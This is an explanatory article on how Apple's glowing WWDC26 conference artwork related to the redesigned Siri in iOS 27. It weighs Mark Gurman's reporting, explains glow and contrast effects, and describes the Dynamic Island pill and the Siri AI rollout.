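# Apple's WWDC26 artwork and the redesign of Siri in iOS 27

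## Background: Siri, its delayed overhaul and iOS 27

Siri is the voice assistant that Apple has built into the iPhone since 2011. In 2026 Apple replaced it with a rebuilt version, Siri AI, which can hold a conversation, look things up on the web and in a user's own messages and photos, and carry out tasks inside apps. Apple changed Siri's appearance at the same time. On 19 April 2026 Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, reported that the glowing "26" in Apple's artwork for its June developer conference was a preview of the new look.

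Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and released it to the public on 14 September with iOS 27, that year's iPhone operating system. Apple labelled it a beta, or test version, and offered it only in English for the first six weeks. It did not make Siri AI available on iPhones in the European Union or on any device in China.

### The conference, the version number and some Apple vocabulary

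Apple shows its new software every June at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), a week of presentations and technical sessions for programmers who write apps for its devices. Developers can install test versions the day Apple shows the software, a public test follows in the summer, and the finished software usually arrives in September alongside new iPhones. The 2026 conference, WWDC26, ran from 8 to 12 June.

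The "26" in the WWDC26 artwork is the year of the conference, but Apple numbers its operating systems for the year ahead, much as car makers do with model years. iOS 27 came out in September 2026 and will be the current version for most of 2027. Apple adopted this system in 2025, when it skipped from iOS 18, released in 2024, to iOS 26. Before then, it numbered its iPhone releases consecutively.

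Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for its AI features and the models behind them. It runs only on newer devices, and its first features arrived with iOS 18.1 in late October 2024, according to 9to5Mac, an Apple news site. Spotlight is the built-in search on Apple devices for apps, files, messages and other content. The Dynamic Island is the black pill-shaped area around the front camera of recent iPhones. It can expand to show activities in progress, such as a timer or a phone call. Liquid Glass is the translucent style of buttons, menus and panels that Apple introduced with iOS 26. Some users found it hard to read, and the release notes reproduced in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* list a slider that adjusts it from "ultra-clear to fully tinted".

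### From the orb to the edge light

For its first nine years, Siri took over the whole screen when a user called it up. In 2020, with iOS 14, Apple shrank it to a small coloured orb at the bottom, so the user could still see what they had been doing. Four years later, with iOS 18, Apple replaced the orb on devices that could run Apple Intelligence with the edge light, a band of shifting colour around the border of the display that showed Siri was active.

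The edge light remained through iOS 26 and was still present in the iOS 27 public beta. BGR's *How To Get Siri AI In The iOS 27 Public Beta* explained that people who installed the beta in the summer of 2026 had to join a waitlist in Settings for the new assistant, and that the side button still brought up the old "glowing borders" until Apple let them in.

### What Apple promised in 2024

Apple had introduced the edge light at WWDC in June 2024, together with a much more ambitious set of abilities. *Apple's Siri Chatbot*, a running summary that the Apple news site MacRumors kept before the 2026 conference, describes these abilities under Apple's headings. With "personal context", Siri would draw on a user's emails, messages, files and photos, so that the user could ask for a recipe a friend had sent or for their own passport number. "Onscreen awareness" would let Siri work with whatever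 was on the display, such as adding an address from a text message to the sender's contact card. Siri would also take actions in and across apps, such as editing a photo and then sending it to someone.

Apple shipped the light that autumn without these abilities. It had built much of its iPhone 16 marketing around the more personal Siri, according to The Keyword, a small technology site. In March 2025 Apple confirmed that the features would be late while a team under Mike Rockwell rebuilt the underlying software. MacRumors also attributes the delay to problems with Siri's architecture. By August 2025 Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, was telling employees that the rebuild had worked and would allow "a much bigger upgrade" than the one Apple had announced.

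In the meantime, Siri had begun accepting typed requests and could pass difficult questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT. But American buyers brought a class action over the difference between what Apple had advertised and what the phone could do, and Apple agreed to settle for $250 million. MacRumors dates the agreement to May 2026, while The Keyword dates it to December 2025. In November 2026, lawyers in the case estimated that claimants would get at least $61 for each eligible iPhone.

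Apple had already given Siri a striking new glow once, which gave owners some reason to think the assistant itself was new, although it was mostly unchanged. News in April 2026 of another glow was therefore decent evidence of how Siri would look, but poor evidence of what it would be able to do or when.

### What the press had reported by early April 2026

By then, press reports had described a Siri that would work as a chatbot, with back-and-forth conversation instead of single commands, and have a separate app. On 1 April, Christoffel (2026) wrote on 9to5Mac, in *iOS 27's new Siri is coming*, that the reported changes went far beyond the 2024 promises and sounded worth the long wait.

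According to MacRumors, Apple had not originally planned to build a rival to ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. It had expected to add AI to its existing apps and features piece by piece, but changed course when chatbots became too popular to ignore. The site's summary, which it kept updating through the spring, describes an app similar to those competitors, with a list or grid of past conversations, chat bubbles like those in Messages, and suggested questions for starting a new chat. MacRumors also cautioned that Apple might hold some features back for later updates, which was reasonable given the delays of the previous two years.

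On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to build Apple's next Foundation Models, the AI models that power Apple Intelligence, on Google's Gemini technology. The companies did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cited an earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. When Apple announced Siri AI in June, it mentioned only its own models, which run partly on the device and partly on servers through a system called Private Cloud Compute.

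### Siri AI and the Siri app

Apple's presentation on 8 June included all of the abilities it had failed to deliver. Siri AI could find a restaurant recommendation in a friend's messages or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It could also answer questions about what was on the screen, draft an email, or edit and share a set of photos. Apple added answers drawn from the web, such as the time and place of the next solar eclipse, and let users ask follow-up questions about almost any answer. The release notes for September also list personal context, app actions and onscreen awareness, which puts their public release about two years and three months after the first demonstration.

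Siri now needed its own app because users can ask follow-up questions and may want to return to a conversation about a holiday or a work problem, unlike a request for a timer or the weather. In the app, they can reopen old conversations or start new ones. The app syncs conversations through iCloud, Apple's online storage service, so a person can start on a Mac and continue on an iPhone. Users can still open Siri without the app by saying "Hey Siri" or pressing the iPhone's side button, and they can now also swipe down from the Dynamic Island. On the iPad and Mac, Apple placed Siri inside Spotlight.

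In *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), Engadget called the overhaul "oft delayed" but reported that Siri AI could answer complex questions and carry out multi-step requests in the site's early testing.

### Which phones and which languages

Many people who installed iOS 27 did not get the new Siri. TechRepublic's *Apple iOS 27* (2026) noted that the operating system runs on every iPhone that could run iOS 26, back to the iPhone 11 from 2019. Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max, or any model from the iPhone 16 onwards, including the iPhone Air and the iPhone Duo. A standard iPhone 15 bought new in 2023 therefore runs iOS 27 with the older assistant. Apple limited a few extras, including more expressive voices and more accurate dictation, to the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro models and later phones that can run its most powerful on-device model.

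Siri AI also runs on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, newer iPad mini models, the Vision Pro headset, and recent Apple Watches paired with a suitable iPhone.

English was the only language available on 14 September. At its iPhone event five days earlier, Apple had said French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish would follow in October, a schedule 9to5Mac attributed to Lilian Rincon, Apple's vice president of AI product marketing. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* noted that Canadian French would not be available at launch. Apple added the other languages on 26 October, according to announcements in its *Newsroom*.

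Apple was still calling Siri AI a beta in November. That month, it brought the assistant to older Apple TV boxes and began testing it on the HomePod mini 2 speaker. Test versions of iOS 27.3 introduced a daily limit on requests that depend on Apple's servers, which is higher for most people who pay for iCloud storage.

### The European Union and China

Siri AI is absent from European iPhones because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. The European Commission, which enforces the law, holds that Apple must give rival assistants access to the same iPhone capabilities that Siri uses, if the user consents. Apple argued in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, that this would let any AI system read and send messages, make purchases and act across apps without adequate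 protection. Apple had proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent, meant to let other assistants use those capabilities safely. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and phase in the intermediary over 18 months.

The Commission refused and gave a very different account of why. In a statement quoted in MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026), it said that Apple had failed to develop a compliant solution and had simply asked for an exemption from its obligations, adding, "That's not an option." Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, then held a call that a Commission spokesperson described to Reuters on 1 July as "constructive".

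Apple and the Commission still had no agreement in mid-August, when Gruber (2026), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, summarised their positions. According to Gruber, Apple wanted to know in advance whether the Trusted System Agent would satisfy the law, because building it could take up to two years, but the Commission wanted to see it built before judging it. An unnamed Commission official had told the *Financial Times* that Apple never supplied a concrete proposal, while Apple said at WWDC that its proposal was quite detailed. Gruber finds Apple more credible because it spoke on the record, but that favours Apple only slightly while the details of the proposal remain private.

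The ban on Siri AI in the EU applies to the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch, but not to the Mac or Vision Pro. The watch is affected because it depends on a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. People there can therefore try the new assistant, but not the version that appears in the Dynamic Island.

The restriction is broader in China. In November 2026, Apple's support pages still listed all of Apple Intelligence as unavailable on devices bought in mainland China while the company worked through regulatory requirements there. By early December, Apple had not announced a launch date for Siri AI in China or on iPhones in the EU.

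## The March artwork and Bloomberg's report of 19 April 2026

Apple published the March artwork with the press release that gave the dates of WWDC26. The graphic shows the name of the conference in stylised lettering on a black background. The "26" at the end glows so brightly that the digits look overexposed, and the white glow has some colour in it. The image description in Six Colors' *Apple sets WWDC 26 for week of June 8* (2026) gets the letters wrong but mentions a "rainbow halo". *The Harsh Glare in the Apple WWDC 26 Logo*, an article from April, compares the look to halation, a photographic effect in which a very bright area spills colour into the dark around it.

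The glow also appears in a short video of the graphic that Greg Joswiak, Apple's senior vice president of worldwide marketing, posted on X when Apple announced the dates. In Gotechtor's *Apple’s WWDC Logo Has a Hidden Detail*, Herby Jasmin called the glow "very deliberate-looking", but he wrote that in April, after Gurman had given people a reason to look for a purpose in it.

Apple used a related image on its developer site to advertise the in-person event at its headquarters on 8 June. It shows two white concentric rings with the same glow. The rings clearly represent the main building at Apple Park, which is ring-shaped. Basic Apple Guy's *WWDC26*, a March post on a site that offers Apple-themed wallpapers, seems to describe the same picture, a dark page with a "softly, almost fuzzily illuminated" Apple Park. The blogger added that its meaning was "anyone's guess."

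Apple did not explain what the artwork meant. In the press release, Apple (2026) promised "incredible updates for Apple platforms, including AI advancements", and its caption identified the graphic only as artwork representing the conference. On its page about the Apple Park event, Apple explained who could apply, how it would choose among applicants and when they would hear, but did not mention the artwork or Siri.

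The phrase "AI advancements" was a plainer hint. According to Macworld's *Apple announces AI-fueled WWDC26 to kick off June 8* (2026), Apple had never before used the term "AI" when announcing the conference, so the magazine expected Apple Intelligence to feature prominently. Six Colors also mentioned the "much-delayed" Apple Intelligence features but did not connect them to the picture. On 2 April, MacRumors used the rings to illustrate *Apple Sending WWDC 2026 Invites to Special Event Lottery Winners* (2026), a story about the draw for places at Apple Park that did not mention Siri's appearance either. One reader, apparently looking at the image, called the event "this black hole".

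### Bloomberg's earlier report on the design

Bloomberg had already described part of the new interface in the week Apple released the artwork. In that story, which the Indian news site ThePrint republished as *Apple plans AI reboot With Siri app* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Siri would move into the Dynamic Island and display the words "Search or Ask". The new interface would replace the edge light. Bloomberg cited people with knowledge of the plans, who asked for anonymity because the plans were private. An Apple spokesperson declined to comment.

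Bloomberg called the Island version "one new design in testing" and explained that Apple's interface designers usually try several options. It mentioned the conference dates and the promise of "AI advancements", both made public only days earlier, but not the artwork.

Bloomberg had learned of both the Island and the prompt from its sources about four weeks before Gurman wrote about the artwork, so he did not deduce them from the image, though some April headlines might suggest he did. In April he added more detail about the glow and suggested that Apple had already shown it publicly.

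### What Gurman reported on 19 April

The April report appeared in Power On, Gurman's Sunday newsletter. The account here relies on outlets that quoted him directly. 9to5Mac's *Apple has already teased Siri’s new design coming in iOS 27* reproduces the main passage, as does Shrivastava (2026), *Apple hints at revamped Siri interface which may arrive with iOS 27*, in the newspaper Business Standard. MacRumors' *WWDC 2026 Graphic Teases Major iOS 27 Feature* quotes some shorter phrases. A few details are available only in paraphrase, though several outlets agree on them.

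Gurman described a design "currently being tested within the company" in which Siri sits within the Dynamic Island. When the user triggers Siri, the Island expands to show the prompt "Search or Ask" and a glowing cursor. He wrote that it "looks similar" to the way Apple lit up the "26" in the logo.

He also reported a "thin glow" around the edges of the Island and the same effect on the search field in the new Siri app. PhoneArena's *Apple hid the biggest iOS 27 iPhone reveal* and AppleInsider both reported that the glow around the Island matched the colours of Siri's animation. The effect stood out most in dark mode. Gurman warned that the interface could still change before Apple presented it in June.

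Gurman's comparison with the "26" is ambiguous, since "it" could mean the cursor or the whole expanded Island. MacRumors took him to mean the cursor, while 9to5Mac wrote that the expanded pill glowed like the artwork. Either way, the resemblance can only be in the light. A text cursor is a thin bar, while the artwork has two large digits, and nothing in the artwork corresponds to the Island's shape, the wording of the prompt or the way the panel opens. From the March artwork alone, someone could perhaps have guessed that Apple was planning something bright on a dark background, but not these other details.

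According to AppleInsider and *What to expect at Apple's WWDC* (Nusca, 2026), Gurman also reported that Apple was working on speed, bug fixes and battery life. He said a memory shortage might delay the next Mac Studio until October and a touchscreen MacBook Pro until January.

### The evidence for the design

The Island and the "Search or Ask" prompt had the best support, because Bloomberg reported them in March and Gurman was still reporting them four weeks later. This is some evidence that Apple had not dropped the design in between, but it is weaker than two independent reports would be, since the same people may have supplied the information for both.

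Bloomberg's March story mentioned a glowing Siri icon that would appear while the assistant worked on a request, but not the glowing cursor, the thin coloured outline or the effect in dark mode. These three details fit with the March description, and someone with access to the test software could easily report them, but in April their only source was one newsletter.

9to5Mac, MacRumors, AppleInsider, Business Standard and the other outlets repeated Gurman's claims without offering sources of their own, so their articles added no independent evidence. AppleInsider called him "generally quite accurate", which is a fair reason to give his reporting some weight. But readers could not tell how many people he had spoken to, how close they were to the design team, or whether he had seen the interface himself.

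In late May, Bloomberg said more about its sources. *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026) included illustrations of the new software, which Bloomberg said were based on "information viewed by Bloomberg" and unnamed sources. Seeing material directly is better than only hearing about it, though it is unclear whether Bloomberg already had that material in April. Less than two weeks before the conference, Gurman kept his caveat. Engadget's *Here's what Apple's Siri overhaul for iOS 27 could look like* quotes him warning that Apple often tests several designs and that the final one could differ.

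Gurman reported that Apple was testing a particular design, and he expected, with some doubt, that Apple would announce it. If Apple had switched to a different interface in May, his expectation would have been wrong, but his report of the tests could still have been correct.

### Whether Apple meant the artwork as a preview

Gurman also made a claim about Apple's intentions, without qualification in the quoted passage: "Siri's new look is what Apple is highlighting in its teaser." He was just as firm in May, when 9to5Mac's *iOS 27’s new Siri design will look like this, per report* quoted him as saying that the interface "was hidden in the company's initial promotion".

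An engineer with an early copy of iOS 27 could describe the cursor in detail, including its colours, without knowing why the marketing department made the "26" glow. To learn the reason, Gurman would have needed to hear from someone who commissioned or drew the artwork, or from someone who had discussed it with them. He cites no such person in the passage that 9to5Mac and Business Standard reproduce.

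MacDailyNews' *Apple’s WWDC 2026 teaser hints at a major Siri redesign* probably mistakes Gurman's own inference for information from his sources. It reports that "sources familiar with the matter" told him the glowing "26" was a direct hint at the new design, which would give his claim about Apple's intentions the same inside support as his description of the interface. But in the quoted passage Gurman draws the connection in his own voice, and *The Harsh Glare in the Apple WWDC 26 Logo* credits his anonymous sources only with the account of the interface.

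Even if Gurman was right about every detail of the software, Apple could have made the artwork without thinking of Siri. A bright shape on black is an easy way to make a poster stand out. Halation is also popular, and *The Harsh Glare* notes that some iPhone photographers buy expensive apps to add it to their pictures. Apple's marketing staff and interface designers might simply have liked the same effect.

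The artwork's designers may also have seen the new Siri and borrowed its look because they liked it, or because Apple wanted its products and advertising to match. The resemblance would then be deliberate, but not intended as a message to the public. Much of the argument about whether Apple "hid" Siri in the logo leaves out this explanation, which is at least as ordinary as a planned clue.

The black background is also weak evidence that Apple had Siri in mind. Gurman said the glow in the software stood out most in dark mode. 9to5Mac gave this as the reason Apple chose black for the artwork, and PhoneArena called the background "deliberate". Business Standard was more cautious, writing that Apple "is believed" to have chosen it for that reason. iClarified's *Apple's WWDC26 Teaser Hints at Major Siri Redesign for iOS 27* (2026) only noted that the two matched. Apple no doubt chose the background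 deliberately, as it would any background, but any glow shows up better against black.

The rings are no more helpful. They have the same light as the "26", which suggests that Apple wanted a consistent look for its conference material. They could be seen as Apple Park or, by someone who already believed Gurman, as the glowing outline of the Dynamic Island.

There were better reasons to believe Gurman. Apple had promised AI news in the same announcement, and the new Siri was the AI product it most needed to show. According to Gotechtor, Bloomberg pointed to the 2024 and 2025 conference logos as earlier hints of new designs, which would make another hint less surprising. In May, Gurman reported that the colours in newer WWDC26 graphics matched those in Siri's animation and text fields. A match in specific colours is less likely to be chance than a match in brightness, but it could still reflect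 a shared house style. The public could see only the graphics until Apple showed the software on 8 June.

Gurman's claim about the artwork was plausible in April, and perhaps more likely than not. It was also the least well supported part of his report, yet two outlets used it to present the rest as more certain. AppleInsider repeated his warning that the design could change, but doubted it would because Apple was already subtly marketing the look. PhoneArena argued that Apple would not put design cues in its promotional material unless it planned to ship them. Both arguments depend on Apple having meant the artwork as a preview. If it didn't, the glowing "26" gave Apple no reason to keep a glowing cursor, and the design could still change, as Gurman had warned.

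## The glow and the dark colours

Gurman based his comparison between the March artwork and the new Siri only on the light. Three optical effects can put a halo around a bright object in a photograph, and the artwork has elements of all three.

AppleInsider described a "light bloom effect" in the artwork and expected a "blown-out" white light in iOS 27. Bloom is the spread of light from a very bright area over its darker surroundings. Every lens scatters a little of the light that passes through it, and the scattered light is visible around a bright lamp. Video games and design software imitate bloom by blurring a copy of the brightest parts of an image and adding it back on top. An area of a photograph is blown out when it is so bright that the camera records plain white, without detail. The white digits of the "26" look blown out.

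*The Harsh Glare in the Apple WWDC 26 Logo* compares the glow to halation, an effect in photographic film. Strong light passes through the film's light-sensitive layers, reflects off the back and exposes the layers again from behind, slightly to the side of where it entered. In colour film the red-sensitive layer usually lies deepest, so the returning light reaches it first and the halo tends to be red or orange. The artwork has halation's white centre and coloured spill, but Six Colors described a "rainbow" halo, whereas film would normally produce one warm colour.

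Chromatic aberration better explains why several colours appear at once. Glass bends blue light more than red, so the colours in a white edge land in slightly different places and leave fringes, often purple or green. These fringes are usually thin in photographs, but the colour in the artwork bleeds softly into the black.

Apple almost certainly made the picture with software, so it did not have to match the behaviour of any particular film or lens. Bloom is the best single word for the result. The colour sits at the edges because a pixel mixes red, green and blue, and in the core all three are at their maximum, which makes white. Further out, they can fade at different rates, which produces colour.

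The halo also makes the digits look brighter than they are. A screen showing an ordinary image cannot display anything brighter than its own white, but people are used to seeing a glow around very bright things such as lamps and headlights. A white shape with a soft gradient around it therefore looks brighter than the same shape with a hard edge.

### Why the glow needs a dark background

A halo adds light to whatever is behind it, and a near-white background can get only slightly brighter. Contrast ratios measure the difference in brightness between two colours. The formula in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard for legible websites, starts with each colour's luminance on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. It adds 0.05 to each to allow for stray light on the screen, then divides the larger number by the smaller. White on black has a ratio of 1.05 / 0.05,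 or 21 to 1, while two identical colours have a ratio of 1 to 1.

Suppose the brightest part of a soft white halo adds 0.10, a tenth of the luminance of full white. Over black, the ratio between halo and background is (0.10 + 0.05) / (0 + 0.05), which is 3 to 1. Over a pale grey with a luminance of 0.90, the same light brings the screen to full white, and the ratio is only (1.00 + 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 1.11 to 1. The halo then fades with distance from the digit:

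| Light the halo adds | Contrast on black | Contrast on near-white |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.00 to 1 | 1.11 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.20 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |

Making the halo brighter would not help on the pale background, because the screen has already reached white. A designer can make the effect visible there with strong colour instead of extra light. Pure blue has a luminance of about 0.07, which gives it a contrast of nearly 8 to 1 against the same pale grey. But the blue is darker than its surroundings, so it looks more like a tint or a coloured shadow than a glow.

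The type of screen matters too. In an LCD, a backlight shines behind the whole picture, and some of its light leaks through the black pixels. An OLED pixel produces its own light and can switch off completely. All iPhones with a Dynamic Island have OLED screens.

The difference between LCD and OLED screens shows in the faint outer part of a halo. If an LCD's black has a thousandth of the luminance of its white, a part of the halo that adds another thousandth is twice as bright as the black around it in a dark room. On an OLED screen, the surrounding pixels emit no light, so the halo can fade to black instead of dark grey. Most of this advantage disappears in a bright room, because reflections are much brighter than both the leaked backlight and the faint edge of the halo.

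### The dark-mode explanation for the artwork

In April, most readers got the idea that dark mode explained the artwork's black background from paraphrases of Gurman's newsletter in outlets such as 9to5Mac and PhoneArena. The reasoning could be Gurman's or the outlets', since the passage that 9to5Mac quotes directly does not mention dark mode. MacRumors and AppleInsider left the idea out of their summaries of the same newsletter, so Gurman may not have emphasized it.

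By late May, in a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, he had written that Apple was using a dark theme in its online conference materials because "at least for now, the new Siri interface uses dark colors", with no light-mode option.

The reason given in April was that the glow stands out most in dark mode, which implies that Siri would also appear in light mode, only less strikingly. The reason given in May was instead that Siri itself would be dark, and 9to5Mac took this to mean that it would look the same whichever mode the owner had chosen.

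Both could be true. The Dynamic Island is black even in light mode, so anything inside it always has a dark background. But light that spills past its edge falls on the app or wallpaper behind it. That background is usually dark in dark mode, so the glow shows, but it is often close to white in light mode, where the right-hand column of the table applies. Apple may also have been testing a somewhat different interface in April.

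Gurman's May explanation is better than the April one in that it gives a specific reason for Apple to avoid white backgrounds in its publicity. As in April, though, the quoted passage cites no source for Apple's motive.

### The colours in the late-May newsletter

In May, Gurman said Siri's colours matched those of a newer graphic on Apple's conference website, the bird logo of Apple's programming language, Swift. He added that the cursor in the search bar would blink in the same colours.

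The passage 9to5Mac quotes does not name those colours, and the outlets that looked at the logo did not quite agree on them. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Redesign Will Use Dark Color Scheme* (2026) described a white bird on black with subtle highlights in pink, dark blue, purple and orange. 9to5Mac saw gold and blue. Tom's Guide's *iOS 27 and Siri could have a new darker look* (2026) called the logo "black and white" in the same sentence that repeated Gurman's point about the colours. Gold and orange are similar, but it is easy to find a match when the colours are this faint.

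MacRumors also noticed that the highlights resembled the edge light but were softer and less saturated. This makes the colours a weaker clue to the redesign, because the bird had much the same palette as the old Siri. The combination of a lot of white light, very little colour and a black background was more distinctive.

Animation files in the first iOS 27 beta, which 9to5Mac posted on X, show a three-dimensional version of the Apple Intelligence logo. Mohammed's *iOS 27 Leak Shows More Siri AI Animations Apple Didn't Demo* describes two joined ribbons that turn from side to side while the assistant listens and rotate and bulge while it thinks. The main colours are orange, pink, blue and purple, almost the same as those MacRumors listed for the Swift bird.

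Apple had not demonstrated these animations, and people replying to the post suspected that it had replaced them or meant them for its writing tools. The animations are therefore poor evidence of how the finished Siri looks, but they do suggest that Apple uses one set of colours across its AI features, which fits the idea of a house style.

### What replaced the edge light

Apple showed the new design on 8 June. Hall (2026) reported that day in *Apple unveils new Siri AI, dedicated app, and enhanced Apple Intelligence features* that a dark-themed interface in the Dynamic Island had replaced the colourful edge effect. A few days later, the market research firm IDC (2026) described a pill that expands to show prompts and "a glowing search state". MacRumors had described something similar in May, a glowing "searching" label that would appear while Siri worked on an answer.

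MacRumors' *Siri Uses Pill Shape to Hide the Dynamic Island in iOS 27* (2026), published on 16 June, when developers already had the first beta, describes the glow most fully. On the iPhone, Siri appears as a swirling, glowing pill that grows out of the Dynamic Island. Apple used a circular orb in most other places, including the Siri app's icon, the iOS 27 promotional artwork, and Siri's first appearance on the iPad, Mac and Vision Pro. Ryan Christoffel made the same comparison in 9to5Mac's *Siri AI hints at new iPhone 18 Pro design change*, calling the iPhone version an oval.

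Gurman reported in April that Siri would have a "thin glow" around the Island. He was right that Siri would glow there, but the swirling pill in the beta was larger and livelier than he had described. Someone who had read only the April report would probably have pictured a black panel with a fine bright outline, whereas in the beta the pill itself glowed.

The edge light had to be visible over anything on the display, including white web pages and documents. White light would have disappeared against those, so strong colour was the practical choice. The glow that replaces the edge light starts from a black area that Apple controls, where paler light stays visible. It is unknown whether Apple's designers reasoned this way, but this explanation fits the softer colours that MacRumors saw in the conference logo.

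The new design also takes up much less of the screen. The edge light surrounded the whole display, which made it hard to miss and suggested that Siri was working on everything shown there. The pill keeps the signal at the top. One of Christoffel's readers suggested that Apple also made the change because an orb works on every Apple device, while a glow around the screen makes little sense on the Vision Pro, a headset whose picture has no visible border. This is a guess, but a sensible one given how many devices now share the orb.

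Some MacRumors readers preferred the old look. In the top-rated comment under the site's June article, which had 15 votes, a reader favoured "the rainbow edge glow" and found the floating bubble less friendly. Another reader, whose comment had seven votes, also missed the old light. These comments from a few people on an enthusiast site, about an early beta, are weak evidence of what iPhone owners in general think.

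Apple kept adjusting the design over the summer, and redrew the Siri app's icon in the fifth beta in August. Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Redesigns Siri Icon in iOS 27 Beta 5* described the new icon as fluid and transparent, closely resembling the glow users see when they call up Siri. One reader of MacRumors' *iOS 27 Beta 5 Brings New Icons for Siri, Safari, Settings* (2026) preferred the earlier icon.

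### Whether Siri has a light version

Gurman qualified his claim about the missing light mode with "at least for now", and the evidence on what Apple did next is incomplete. A light version would be much more noticeable in the Siri app, which fills the screen, than in the Dynamic Island pill, which would have a black surround in any case.

MacRumors' *iOS 27's Siri App and 'Search or Ask' Feature Shown* (2026) described Bloomberg's late-May illustrations and said that the app had a dark interface "by default". This could mean that there is another setting, though MacRumors may have meant only that the app was dark. Hall's description from announcement day mentions only the dark theme.

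The hint of a light version comes from the file names of two images on 9to5Mac. The picture at the top of *iOS 27 adds an all-new app to your iPhone’s Home Screen* (Miller, 2026) is named "siri-ai-27-light". Three days later, the site illustrated Christoffel's article on the shape of Siri with a file named "siri-ai-27-dark". The names look like a pair, but they could equally refer to two versions of the interface or to two versions of an illustration, one on a pale background and one on a dark one. 9to5Mac chose the names in either case, so they don't show that iOS has a light setting.

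Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* (2026), written in July after using the beta, covers the Siri app and interface changes but doesn't mention a light Siri. This is only slight evidence against a light version, since a reviewer could easily leave out something so ordinary. The best-supported conclusion is that Apple announced Siri with a dark theme in June. These accounts don't settle whether the September release had a light option, which Apple could have added during the three months of betas.

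### Legibility

The dark colours have a clear advantage for text, because white on black has the maximum contrast ratio of 21 to 1, far above the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines' minimum of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. However, some people with astigmatism see light letters on black as blurred or haloed, which accessibility writers call halation. A light version of the Siri app could be easier for them to read.

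The glow itself matters less to legibility, provided people can use Siri without it. The guidelines set a minimum contrast of 3 to 1 for graphics that people need in order to understand or operate an interface. In the worked example, the brightest part of the halo just reaches that ratio on black and falls well short on near-white. A user who cannot see the faint outline in light mode can still see the pill expand and read the prompt inside it.

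Translucency is more likely to cause trouble. In May, MacRumors reported that Siri would show its results in a translucent panel, and the contrast of text on such a panel depends partly on what is behind it. Several changes in iOS 27 should make translucent surfaces in general easier to read. According to Engadget, Apple added darker outlines around translucent menus and brighter reflections to separate the layers, and the Liquid Glass slider can make panels and other elements look almost solid. Apple said it had also made app icons sharper and more defined.

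The first beta fixed a related problem with the highlights on the edges of home screen icons. In iOS 26, these highlights shifted as the user moved the phone, and the icons seemed to some people to lean left. Gizmodo (2026) reported that Apple had removed the moving highlights and left fixed ones at the top and bottom, which ended the illusion.

Bright edges still annoyed some users in August. In the comments on MacRumors' article about the fifth beta, one reader complained of a "shimmering white border around everything", and another asked what the point of dark mode was if Apple put a light border around every element. Both were objecting to the whole interface rather than to Siri, but the borders bothered them for the same reason that Siri's glow works, which is that even a thin line of light is conspicuous on a black background.

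## Siri inside the Dynamic Island

Siri's glowing pill sits over an opening near the top of the iPhone's display. The opening holds the front camera and the sensors for Face ID, Apple's face-recognition system. It cannot show images, so text and buttons have to go beside or below it. iOS draws a black shape around the opening. Because black pixels on these screens give off no light, the shape is hard to distinguish from the hardware. When iOS enlarges the shape, the opening seems to grow, although its size is fixed.

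MacRumors noted in June that Siri's pill hides the cutouts in the Dynamic Island just as other Island animations do. Any part of the pill that overlaps the camera must be dark, whatever colours swirl around it.

### What the Island was for

Apple introduced the Dynamic Island in 2022 on the iPhone 14 Pro and 14 Pro Max. iDownloadBlog's list of its launch features separates short alerts, such as a low battery or newly connected AirPods, from ongoing activities, such as a phone call, a timer, music or map directions. Apple calls the ongoing ones Live Activities. Other companies' apps can use them too, and BGR's *4 Things You Probably Didn't Know The iPhone's Dynamic Island Could Do* gives taxi rides, food deliveries and flights as the most common examples.

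AT&T's customer guide *Dynamic Island* explains the controls. Tapping the Island during a call returns the user to the call screen, while holding it brings up the sound settings and a way to hang up. Holding it while a timer runs lets the user pause or end the timer. In each case, the Island lets the user monitor something they have already started elsewhere.

Siri's answer may need several lines of text or a picture. The edge light could not hold these, so the answer had to appear elsewhere on the screen. The animation and the answer now appear in the same place, so the user knows where to look, although a long answer covers the top of the open app.

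*Apple Unveils Siri AI at WWDC 2026 with a Dedicated App*, Das Gupta's article for the technology site Beebom, called the new arrangement "far less intrusive" than a Siri that took over the entire display, but neither the orb nor the edge light did that.

### From a question to a conversation

Apple demonstrated the whole sequence at its June keynote. According to the transcript in WWDC Index's *Keynote* (2026), Apple's Justin Titi explained that users can say "Hey Siri" or use the side button, then asked, "What's the schedule for opening weekend of the World Cup?"

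On an iPhone with a Dynamic Island, either method brings up the glowing pill. According to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, a guide to the beta, an animation plays while Siri processes the request, and the pill then expands into a short response, which is how Titi got the schedule. For some subjects, the response is a card in the style of the relevant app. A weather question brings up the current forecast, and a question about appointments lists them as the Calendar app would.

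Titi then pulled down "at the bottom" of the answer, which opened a longer conversation with much more information. The part to pull is a grey bar at the lower edge of the Siri window, according to iPhone Life's *Start Typing to Siri Right from Your Home Screen*. MacRumors found that swiping down on a response also brings up a text bar for another question and a "+" button for adding images or documents.

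The rest of the demonstration took place in this larger view. Titi wanted to hold a watch party for Brazil against Morocco and asked for typical dishes from both countries, which Siri listed with pictures. When asked about a dessert that Titi's daughter Maria had mentioned, Siri searched the phone and found Maria's message about coconut cookies. It then put everything into a menu and drafted a message to a group chat called Goal Chasers, which Titi could have edited before sending.

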